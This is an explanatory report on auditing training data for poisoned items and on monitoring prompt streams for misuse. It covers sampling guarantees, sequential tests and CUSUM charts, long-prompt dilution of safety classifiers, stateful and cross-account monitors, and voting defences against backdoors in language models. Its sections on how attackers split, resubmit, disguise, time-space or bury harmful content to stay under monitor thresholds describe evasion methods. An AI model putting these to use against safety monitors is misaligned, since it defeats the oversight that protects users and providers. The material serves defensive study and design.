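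The company should attach the audit rule, proof that it wrote the rule before the audit, and a cryptographic hash of the dataset (a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data). If models read any of the data, the company should name them and report their detection rates separately. It should also list any earlier audits that failed, because each repeat gives the dataset another chance to pass.

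## What happens to the guarantee when contributors split, resubmit or disguise data?

A 5% miss probability applies to one fixed dataset that a company screens once. But a contributor can spread harmful items over several files, resubmit a rejected file, or disguise harmful items so that reviewers don't recognise them. Good records and stricter rules can counter the first two tactics. Disguise is harder to counter because it lowers the detection rate, *s*, and reading more of the data may not make up for that.

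### Contributors who know the rule

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes ordinary quality control, which treats defects as accidents, from inspection games, in which someone may break the rules on purpose and plan around the inspector. The designer of a data screen should assume that contributors know the sample size, the definition of harm and what the company does when it finds harmful data. The company needs to keep secret only which items it will draw.

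Ticket checks on public transport show why this can be enough. If a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and inspectors check a random 5% of passengers, a fare dodger pays an average of €3 per trip, the same as an honest passenger, so publishing the inspection rate does no harm. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) applied this reasoning to Munich, where the city treasurer had complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in advance. A data screen has the same weakness if a contributor can predict which items will be sampled.

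The contributor therefore has to hand over the complete dataset before the company draws the sample. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to do this that would also work for data. The paper studies how a customer can check that an outside provider trained a model as agreed. The provider first seals its training records with a cryptographic hash. After the customer acknowledges the seal, a public service publishes a random number, which together with the hash determines the sample. Neither side can choose the sample, and anyone can check it afterwards. This fails if the provider can prepare several sealed versions and pick one after seeing the random number. The prototype used the auditor's own random numbers instead of a public service.

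Every item should have the same chance of selection unless the company has a good reason to treat some differently. Otherwise, a contributor who knows which part of a file gets less attention can put the harmful items there.

Warning signs can shorten an audit, but only if the tampering produces them. Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step training run by focusing checks on steps with unusual records. When five steps had the wrong learning rate, the auditor needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of selecting one of them, compared with 37 under uniform sampling, and the audit took about half as long. When the provider had skipped five updates, none of those steps looked unusual enough to be prioritized. The auditor then needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. The researchers calculated these numbers using their knowledge of the tampering, which a real auditor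 wouldn't have.

### Splitting

Suppose a contributor spreads 250 harmful items evenly over ten files of 100,000 items. Reviewers read 1.19% of each file and recognise every harmful item they read. The chance that a particular file passes is:

(1 − 0.0119)^25 ≈ 74%

The chance that all ten files pass is 0.741^10, or about 5%, so the company still has about a 95% chance of finding something. But if it rejects only the files in which it found something, seven or eight will get through on average, with about 185 of the 250 harmful items. If it also asks for replacements and the contributor keeps sending similar files, ten will have passed after 13 or 14 submissions on average. Those ten will contain the full 250 harmful items.

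The guarantee therefore holds only if one detection stops every linked file, including everything from the same contributor and everything intended for the same training run. The IAEA manual applies the same rule to a theft divided among several groups of containers.

Making each file pass a stricter test is a poor defence against splitting. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 25 harmful items in a file, reviewers would have to read 11.3% of it, almost ten times as much as before. The contributor could then split the items into even smaller groups.

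The company also has to wait for the whole set before it starts training. If it trains on each file as it arrives, there is about a 17% chance that the first six files all pass, in which case the model will have been trained on 150 harmful items before anything is found in the seventh.

### Resubmission

A contributor whose file fails can submit it again and hope for a luckier sample. If each attempt gets a fresh random sample and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is:

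1 − 0.95^k

If each submission independently has a 5% chance of passing review, the chance that at least one passes is 23% after five attempts, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45. The real chance may be higher if the company explains each rejection, because the contributor learns what reviewers recognise. That would be one reason to keep rejection messages vague, even though vague messages frustrate honest developers.

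Whether resubmission is worthwhile depends on what a failed attempt costs. In Avenhaus's simplest model, a violator gains *d* if nobody notices and loses *b* if the inspector does, while honest behaviour earns zero. The expected gain from cheating is *d*β − *b*(1 − β), which is negative only if:

β < b / (b + d)

With a β of 5%, the screen deters a contributor whose possible gain is less than 19 times the possible loss, *b*. But if rejected contributors can try again without penalty, *b* is close to zero and practically no screen will deter anyone. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they penalize honest contributors.

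A company can strengthen deterrence by announcing its rule and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses repeated inspections with a limited budget. In its model, if the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain. A company should therefore not let contributors see when it has used up its audit budget.

Manufacturers have long had rules about resubmission. Under the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), a supplier can resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or repairing the defective ones. *MIL-PRF-19500P*, a US military specification for semiconductor devices, lets manufacturers resubmit some failed lots once, with twice the sample and no further failures allowed. If the earlier plan to read 11,912 of a million items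 doubled the sample on the second attempt, β for that attempt would fall to about 0.24%. The chance of a bad dataset passing on either attempt would then be about 5.2%, compared with almost 10% if the sample stayed the same.

To allow more attempts, the company can divide a total risk of 5% among them. It might set β at 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and halve it again for each later attempt. These risks never add up to more than 5%, however often the contributor tries. The first three samples would contain 14,648, 17,376 and 20,097 items, so each is only about 2,700 items larger than the last.

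Some factory inspection rules work less well against deliberate attacks. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 edition of the sampling standard, inspectors switch to stricter sampling after two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and switch back once five in a row pass. This makes sense for a factory that has repaired a machine, but a dishonest contributor could send five clean deliveries to earn lighter inspection. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before inspectors switch back. A data company could require an explanation of how harmful items got into a delivery before it relaxes inspection.

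### Linking contributors and counting across deliveries

These rules depend on knowing who sent each file. If a rejected contributor can return under a new name, each name gets a fresh 5% chance, and the chance that at least one of 14 names succeeds is back up to 51%. The company can make this harder by tying accounts to contracts, verified businesses or payment details. It can also compare new files with rejected ones to find shared items or templates. A resemblance doesn't prove that two contributors are the same person, so it should lead to a joint review rather than automatic punishment.

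The company also needs to keep two running counts of harmful items. The first is kept for each contributor and includes items from rejected files, so the company can detect someone who sends a few at a time over many months. The second is kept for each training run and combines the items from all contributors whose data goes into the same model, whether or not they are working together. If a customer trains a model in stages, the second count should continue from one stage to the next.

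Both counts have to allow for the items nobody read. When reviewers read 1.19% of the data, each harmful item they find represents about 84 on average. A company that waited for 250 confirmed items before acting would tolerate around 21,000 harmful items.

Provenance records make this possible. For each item, they should show who supplied it and when, how the supplier produced it, and which training runs used it. The 1989 military standard similarly requires suppliers to identify lots and keep them intact. Working out a model's data sources after training is less reliable. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) looks for statistical traces of a dataset in the finished model, and has to allow for these traces being weaker there than in the original data.

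### Sampling when sources differ in risk

Provenance records also let the company use stratified sampling, in which it divides the data into groups and samples each one separately. According to Avenhaus, an inspector does best to put more effort where violations would be more profitable, and violators concentrate there too.

Suppose the million items come from a long-standing supplier (700,000), a new contractor (250,000) and an open website (50,000), and that reviewers recognise every harmful item they read. The table shows how much of each source they read under three plans. The number in brackets is the smallest number of harmful items, all from that source, that they would have at least a 95% chance of catching.

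| Plan | Long-standing supplier | New contractor | Open website | Total items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.19% (250) | 1.19% (250) | 1.19% (250) | 11,913 |
| Same work, moved to riskier sources | 0.5% (598) | 2.36% (126) | 5% (59) | 11,912 |
| Equal minimum, plus extra reading | 1.19% (250) | 2% (149) | 5% (59) | 15,839 |

Moving the work gives much better protection against the website and the new contractor without extra reading. But if an attacker gets into the trusted supplier's systems, 250 harmful items from that supplier have a 29% chance of going unnoticed. The third plan avoids this by keeping the same minimum everywhere, but it requires about a third more reading. It is the safer choice when the company isn't sure of its risk ranking.

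Cluster sampling selects whole groups at random, such as all the items from certain contributors. Reviewers who see one contributor's items together may notice a pattern that single items don't reveal. But, as with reading a few whole files, a small random sample of contributors will probably miss a single dishonest one.

A better approach is to sample individual items from the whole dataset and read all of a contributor's items only after finding a harmful one. If one contributor supplied 1,000 items, 250 of them harmful, a random sample of 11,912 items from the dataset would include about three of the harmful ones on average. Reading the contributor's other items would then take about 17 hours at a minute each.

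### Checking that the provider used the screened data

Screening achieves little if someone replaces the data before training. This is a risk for a company that hires a cloud provider to train its model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check the provider's work.

During training, the provider sends the customer hashes of the model's intermediate states. The system divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. After training, the customer selects some blocks, and a secure part of the provider's hardware repeats their calculations and compares the results. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training has finished, because earlier checks could reveal which blocks the customer tends to choose.

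If the customer checks a random fraction π of the blocks and the provider has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of detection is about:

1 − (1 − π)^k

This is the formula for screening a dataset with perfect reviewers, except that blocks replace items. A dishonest provider will therefore try to affect as few blocks as possible.

In one calculation, the provider replaces 10% of the 2,048 examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B. A random check of 20% of the blocks has only a 35.9% chance of catching this, which is what the formula gives when *k* is 2. But replaced examples always enter the model through its input blocks, so checking only those raises the chance of detection to 97.8% with half as many checks. Those checks appear to equal 10% of all blocks, which would mean the customer checks most of the input blocks. A smaller share is enough when the tampering is spread across more input blocks.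 In another example, 1,401 poisoned examples affect at least 22 input blocks, and checking 10% of the input blocks catches them about 90% of the time.

Checking inputs works because the customer hashes the data before handing it over, so replaced examples produce the wrong hash. But examples that were harmful from the start match their hashes and pass. Xia and colleagues' system has the same limitation. These audits can therefore show that a provider used the dataset named in a certificate, but not that the dataset was safe. AFTUNE also made training 11% to 36% slower for the two language models in the main tests.

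### Disguise

Disguising harmful items lowers *s*, the share of harmful items read that reviewers recognise, but doesn't affect which items are randomly selected for review. The table assumes that 250 of a million items are harmful and that the company expected reviewers to recognise 80% of the harmful items they read. It therefore planned to read 1.49% of the dataset.

| Actual detection rate, *s* | Chance of missing all 250 with the planned sample | Chance of missing all 250 after reading everything |
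|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 47% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 96% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If *s* is 20%, the company can restore the guarantee by reading four times as much, but no sample size can restore it if the detection rate is zero.

A very low detection rate can be useful when there are enough chances to catch someone. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes audits of companies that secretly run a cheaper version of the model a customer is paying for. A 1% chance of detecting each dishonest answer is enough because the company answers so many requests. A poisoned dataset may contain only a few hundred harmful items, so a 1% rate can fail even if reviewers read all of them.

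Someone who takes only a little nuclear material from each container has to tamper with more containers, so inspectors need fewer precise measurements to catch them. In the IAEA's example with 12,000 containers, 96 precise measurements are enough to back up the 470 quick checks. But a disguised training example is not necessarily weaker than an obvious one, so an attacker who disguises data may not need more examples.

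The IAEA's way of reporting results is easier to copy. According to Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), its experts calculate the chance of detection for a range of scenarios, from a few large falsifications to many small ones, and report the lowest chance. A company can do the same for each kind of harmful example it wants to keep out. Reading the examples may not help at all with some data, such as faithful paraphrases that secretly carry a trait. In those cases, the company would do better to investigate how the supplier produced the data.

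## How should thresholds be set for streams of prompts?

Prompts keep arriving and need answers within seconds, so a company can't hold them back for an audit as it can a training dataset, and it never has a complete collection from which to draw a fixed-size sample. A poisoned training example usually needs many others to change a model, but a single answer to a prompt could give someone working instructions for an attack. There may be no harmless number of such answers, and therefore no effective count on which to base a limit.

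A provider has to decide whether to answer each prompt and whether to restrict the account that sent it. Other traffic can dilute the evidence only for the second decision, which usually has to draw on many prompts.

### What the providers do

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI cuts off organisations that repeatedly make high-risk requests, usually after seven days. Before the cutoff, the organisation gets errors and a warning email. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs extra checks.

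OpenAI's customers can attach an optional safety identifier to each request, a code that shows which of their users sent it. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that identifier alone. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold, an organisation without identifiers may temporarily lose access for everyone. If the organisation uses identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

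In mid-2026, OpenAI also described account-level checks for biology and cybersecurity. A high volume of recent risky requests could trigger extra checks on every request the account sent to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. "High volume" sounds more like a count of risky requests than a share of all requests, though OpenAI gave no numbers. A later help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, doesn't mention the account-level rule, so OpenAI may have changed that rule.

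Anthropic and Google have similar systems. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy allows staff to review a Gemini API project that consistently shows suspicious activity, and Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose. On its cloud service, Google may suspend customers for "recurring or severe abuse", so one serious case might be enough. But it exempts customers with a master agreement from some of this logging by default. None of the three companies gives its thresholds in these documents.

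They also disclose little about how often they are wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The successful appeals were about 11% of all appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because most banned users didn't appeal and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful prompts.

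### How ordinary traffic hides misuse

A user can stay under a limit on the flagged share of a week's prompts by sending more harmless ones. In a large organisation's shared account, other people's harmless prompts have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 10,000 people send a million prompts a week through one company's account, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If one person then sends another 200 prompts, half of them harmful and flagged, the company's flagged share rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

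A limit on the number of flags has the opposite problem. The company's honest users produce about 1,000 false flags a week, so any limit low enough to catch the one person would also suspend the company. Counting flags separately for each user solves both problems, provided the company sends reliable identifiers and the user can't open another account.

Users can also dilute misuse by spreading it over time. If a provider suspends accounts that reach five violations in a week and resets the count each week, someone who commits four a week will accumulate 208 in a year without being suspended. A shorter window makes this worse, while a longer one gives honest users more time to accumulate false flags.

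### Testing a stream one prompt at a time

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, suits streams of prompts as well as dataset audits. The provider chooses two flag rates, one typical of honest accounts and one that would indicate misuse. After each prompt, the provider updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the account's record is under the misuse rate than under the honest rate.

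Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of an honest account's prompts and 1% of a misused account's. The provider wants at most about a 1% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 5% chance of a miss (β). Wald's limits are:

alarm if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.01 = 95

accept if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.0505

The ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 10 (0.01/0.001), and each unflagged prompt multiplies it by about 0.991 (0.99/0.999). After 330 unflagged prompts in a row, the ratio falls below 0.0505 and the provider accepts the account. If the first two prompts are both flagged, the ratio reaches 100 and raises an alarm. Two flags still raise an alarm if up to five unflagged prompts come before the second flag. Later in the test, an alarm usually takes three or four flags.

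On average, the test needs about 440 prompts to decide about an honest account and 360 for a misused one. A test with a fixed sample size and similar error rates would need about 775. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. *SweepSketch* (2026) uses this result to design a detector for network attacks. The test's actual false-alarm rate is about 0.4% rather than 1%, because a single flag often takes the ratio well past 95.

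The problem arises after the provider accepts an account. A factory inspector can move on to the next lot, but the account keeps sending prompts, so the provider has to restart the test with a ratio of 1, which erases the account's record each time.

Suppose an account sends one flagged prompt in every 300, evenly spaced. Each cycle of 300 prompts multiplies the ratio by 10 for the flag and by about 0.067 for the 299 unflagged prompts, or 0.67 overall. The ratio never rises above 10, and the provider accepts the account about every 2,400 prompts. After 100,000 prompts, the account has sent 333 flagged ones without triggering an alarm. The test is working as designed, since a flag rate of 0.33% is closer to the rate the provider assumed for honest accounts. But if all 333 requests were harmful, the provider should have tested for something other than the flag rate.

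Restarting the test also adds false alarms. An honest account that sends a million prompts will go through the test about 2,300 times and set off roughly ten alarms.

A provider could avoid restarts by never accepting anyone. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that updates a likelihood ratio indefinitely and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. If the model of honest behaviour is right, an honest sequence causes an alarm with probability at most α, however long it runs. If α is 1%, the alarm level is 100.

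If this is applied to a whole account, though, earlier unflagged prompts offset later flags. After 10,000 unflagged prompts, the ratio in the example is so low that it would take 42 flags in a row to raise an alarm. Someone who took over a long-established account could do a lot of damage before then.

### CUSUM charts

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart removes that credit. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 to detect when a process changes. It adds up the logarithm of each step's likelihood ratio but never lets the total fall below zero:

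S_new = max(0, S_old + z)

With the same flag rates, *z* is ln 10, or 2.30, for a flagged prompt and −0.009 for an unflagged one. The provider raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that this rule is equivalent to considering every possible starting point for the change and using the one with the strongest evidence. Ten thousand clean prompts therefore leave *S* at zero, and two or three flags close together still raise an alarm.

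If the provider sets *h* to 4.55, the logarithm of 95, it catches an account with a 1% flag rate after about 330 prompts on average, and an honest account causes a false alarm about every 33,000 prompts. Raising *h* by 2.30, the equivalent of one more flag, makes false alarms about ten times rarer, but detection then takes about 490 prompts.

The effect of a flag also wears off in CUSUM. After one flag, about 255 unflagged prompts bring the total back to zero, so evenly spaced misuse at one prompt in 300 never causes an alarm. Lowering the assumed misuse rate would catch some slower misuse but make misuse harder to tell from ordinary false flags.

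The calculation also assumes that flags on an honest account are independent, but often they won't be. For example, a novelist writing a violent chapter may produce a dozen flags in an afternoon. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change detection for monitoring deployed models, but suggests that a better test for conversations would account for how each observation depends on earlier ones.

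### Counting violations

Neither benign traffic nor waiting can lower a cumulative count. The table compares five rules, using invented limits. The honest customer sends a million prompts a week, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, and reviewers wrongly confirm one false flag in 1,000. The misused account sends one harmful prompt in every 300, evenly spaced. The detector flags all of these harmful prompts and nothing else from the account, and reviewers confirm every flag.

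| Rule for an alarm | False alarms for the honest customer | When it catches the misused account |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of a week's prompts flagged | Practically none | Never |
| Sequential test, restarted after each decision | About 10 a week | Never |
| CUSUM with *h* = 4.55 | About 30 a week | Never |
| Every 10 flags | About 100 a week | After about 3,000 prompts |
| Every 3 confirmed violations | About one every three weeks | After about 900 prompts |

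Counting confirmed violations works best here, but reviewers would need about 17 hours a week to read this customer's flags at a minute each. Even if reviewers rarely made mistakes, a large customer would be wrongly suspended every few weeks. If the provider counts confirmed violations separately for each of 10,000 users, an average user gets a false confirmation about once in 10,000 weeks. Separate CUSUM charts for each user wouldn't reduce the total number of false alarms much, but each alarm would affect one person instead of the whole company.

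A threshold of three is still too high for the worst requests. A provider can instead score requests by severity and restrict an account when its total reaches a limit. For example, if an insult scores 1 point, a request for working malware 30 and a request for help with a biological weapon 100, a limit of 100 restricts the account after one request of the last kind. But if the detector wrongly puts one prompt in 100,000 into that category, a customer sending a million prompts a week will trigger about ten false alarms a week. The provider could block the answer immediately and have a person check the flag before suspending the account.

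These weights measure possible harm, not evidence of misuse. An insult may be unmistakable but minor, and an ambiguous question about a pathogen may be dangerous if the person means harm. A CUSUM instead weights a flag by how much more common it is in misused accounts than in honest ones. A flag that appears on 1% of a misused account's prompts and 0.01% of an honest one's adds 4.6 to the score, so one such flag is enough to pass a threshold of 4.55.

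A sensible system would combine several of these rules. It could block dangerous requests individually, use CUSUM to detect sudden changes, and keep a permanent count of confirmed violations to catch slow misuse. The provider can keep that count after it deletes the prompts, although someone who appeals much later may then have no record of the prompts to dispute.

### Dilution inside a long prompt

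Safety classifiers can also miss a harmful passage in a long prompt, such as a request buried in pasted code. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this by placing short harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages. It tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately. On average, they recognised 76% of the harmful texts at 256 words but only 25% at about 32,000 words.

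Length alone didn't explain the drop. When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In six classifiers they examined more closely, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level as they added harmless text. The drop in detection varied a lot between classifiers. WildGuard-7B went from recognising 86% of harmful texts to almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%.

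Averaging is easy to analyse in simpler detectors that score each token. Suppose a 50,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens. Those tokens score 0.9 and the others score 0.05. The average is:

(100 × 0.9 + 49,900 × 0.05) / 50,000 ≈ 0.052

That is almost the same as for a harmless prompt. If the detector instead averages the scores within 100-token windows and takes the highest average, a window that covers the passage scores 0.9 no matter how much text surrounds it.

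But a long prompt has many windows, and each can cause a false flag. If a harmless prompt has 500 separate windows, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, it has a 39% chance of at least one. To keep this at 1%, the provider would have to cut the rate per window to about 0.002%, which would make the detector miss more harmful passages.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of combining scores from activation probes. Like Fomin's detectors, these probes read a language model's internal activity, so they use far less compute than running a second language model. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful cybersecurity requests placed in very long prompts and on ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

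| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores, same training as the weighted average | 0% | 44.0% |

The two averages missed nearly every attack. Using the highest single-token scores caught every attack but flagged 44% of the ordinary prompts. Averaging over short windows worked much better, probably because one odd token has less effect on a ten-token average. The designers had set every probe's cut-off without using long prompts, so the 44% might have been lower with a cut-off chosen for long prompts.

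A weighted-average probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of ordinary prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train. Kramár and colleagues also found that their chosen probe made fewer errors overall when its least confident classifications, about 8% of prompts, were passed to a language model. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

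The same approach works with classifiers that read text directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that checks overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four passes with 4,096-token windows. Without overlap, a boundary could cut a harmful passage in two. Checking one window at a time won't catch harm that depends on combining distant parts of a text, so a provider should also run a classifier over the whole prompt.

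A provider should measure false alarms on the unit it plans to block. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. In one of Gao's tests, a probe ranked harmful cases above harmless ones fairly reliably (AUC 0.92), but it detected none of 38 harmful cases with a cut-off meant to give 5% false alarms per task.

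According to Gao, choosing that cut-off requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks to support a limit of 5% false alarms per task at 95% confidence, however many prompts each task contains. The tasks must also resemble the ones the detector will see later. Two cut-offs that should have given 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20% on new tasks.

### Monitors that keep state

Some misuse is visible only across several messages, because each request looks harmless alone. A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on synthetic conversations in which a user split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. With false alarms limited to 10% of benign conversations, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while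 one given the whole conversation caught 96%.

Many alarms came at the wrong time, however. Pramod and colleagues marked the period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. The full-history monitor raised its first alarm within this period in only 17% of harmful conversations. Its first alarm usually came too early. When the researchers instructed the monitor to judge the agent's actions instead of the content of the conversation, the share of well-timed alarms rose to 43%, and the overall detection rate stayed almost the same. An early alarm can interrupt someone whose request the model was about to refuse anyway.

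Rereading the whole conversation at every step takes a lot of compute, so a probe can instead carry forward a compact summary. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe updates its summary with every token. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions and flagged 5.4% of benign sessions. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source, it flagged 0.56%.

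The same probe would have flagged most of the successful attacks that another company's automated tester had recorded against Beam, which would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the tester could not adapt its attacks to the probe. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack also went unflagged, so Alfano and colleagues haven't shown that the probe would stop a persistent attacker.

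A monitor that resets with every conversation can't take into account what the user did in earlier ones. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, even if no single session reveals harmful intent. It also warns that compressing a user's history into one simple measure can lose important evidence among irrelevant material. This is another form of dilution, and a reason to store the most serious findings separately instead of averaging them into the user's general record.

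Misuse spread over several accounts is the hardest case, because even a permanent count for each account may stay low. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group and, if the total is large enough, has a language model examine the related requests together. Adding benign requests to a group can't lower that sum, though it would lower an average.

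Benign traffic still made detection harder. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false alarms on 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with false alarms on about 1.5% of benign conversations.

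Real services probably have a much larger proportion of benign traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a provider with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 15,000 of them. For now, cross-account alarms seem better for choosing cases to investigate than for banning people automatically.

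## What limits the damage from harmful examples that get through?

Screening gives the company an upper limit on the number of harmful items still in its data, which was 49 in the earlier audit of 998,000 items. This is far below the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining, but the PoisonForge attacks used only ten examples. The company can reduce the remaining risk by choosing a training method that tolerates a few dozen harmful items, or by repairing and testing the model afterwards.

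### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a training method with a provable tolerance for harmful examples. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. Each item goes into only one part, so adding or removing an item can change at most one vote.

The developer has to assign each item to a part by a fixed rule that depends only on the item itself. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values. If they had assigned images to the parts in rotation, one extra image near the start would have moved all the later ones to different parts.

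Suppose 101 models vote 76 to 25 for an answer. Twenty-five harmful items can switch at most 25 votes, which leaves the original answer ahead by 51 to 50. In general, the number of harmful items that an answer survives is:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The result should be rounded down, and it can be one lower if a tie would go to the runner-up. An answer is guaranteed to survive 250 harmful items only if it leads by more than 500 votes, which takes more than 500 models even if they all agree. With 201 models, the vote would have to be at least 150 to 51 for an answer to survive the 49 items that the audit couldn't rule out.

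This guarantee covers prompts that contain an unknown trigger, because the developer counts the votes on the prompt that the user sent. It also holds no matter how innocent the harmful items look. But the figure of 49 comes from the audit, so it has a 5% chance of being wrong and leaves out any items that the auditors couldn't recognise.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

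| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, using more models made the guarantee worse. A model trained on 200 photographs is often wrong, so the votes were too scattered to give any answer a large lead.

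There may be an unavoidable limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a model needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture is true, voting among separate models is already close to the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

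Models need fewer examples if they start with some trusted knowledge. Levine and Feizi tested this for an attacker who can change the labels but not the images. All the models shared features learned from the full set of unlabelled photographs, and only the labels were divided among them. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly after 392 labels were changed. Fine-tuning is similar because every model can start from the same pretrained one.

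### Guarantees for language models

Extending the vote to written answers is difficult because an attacker who changes one token may change every later token too, and hundreds of models will rarely write the same paragraph. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee that no token of the answer will change from a guarantee that the model won't produce a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, because a harmless change of wording doesn't matter.

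They tested the second guarantee on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

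Training all 500 models took under two hours on one GPU because each was trained on only 100 examples, but using them to answer queries was slow. One model took 0.3 seconds to produce an answer, while running all 500 in turn on the GPU took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require just as much computing. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers' computation, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

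The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary conversation. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences into 20 parts and used the best of their voting rules. This guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of an average answer wouldn't change if an attacker altered one example. With nine altered examples, the guarantee covered about one token.

Voting may still help when there are too many poisoned examples for any guarantee to hold. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention subjects such as Tesla or Starbucks. For the worst-affected model, voting reduced the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Voting lowered the rate in every case they tried, perhaps partly because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

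These guarantees apply only to the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. They don't cover a backdoor already in the pretrained model, because every voter would inherit it. Dividing the pretraining data among 500 models would avoid that, but each model would learn from far too little text.

### Keeping what different sources agree on

A method that requires less compute also trains separate models but produces a single one for users. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes one "teacher" model on each supplier's data. The teachers then jointly write new answers to the training prompts, choosing each token by a rule that favours agreement, and a fresh model trains on those answers.

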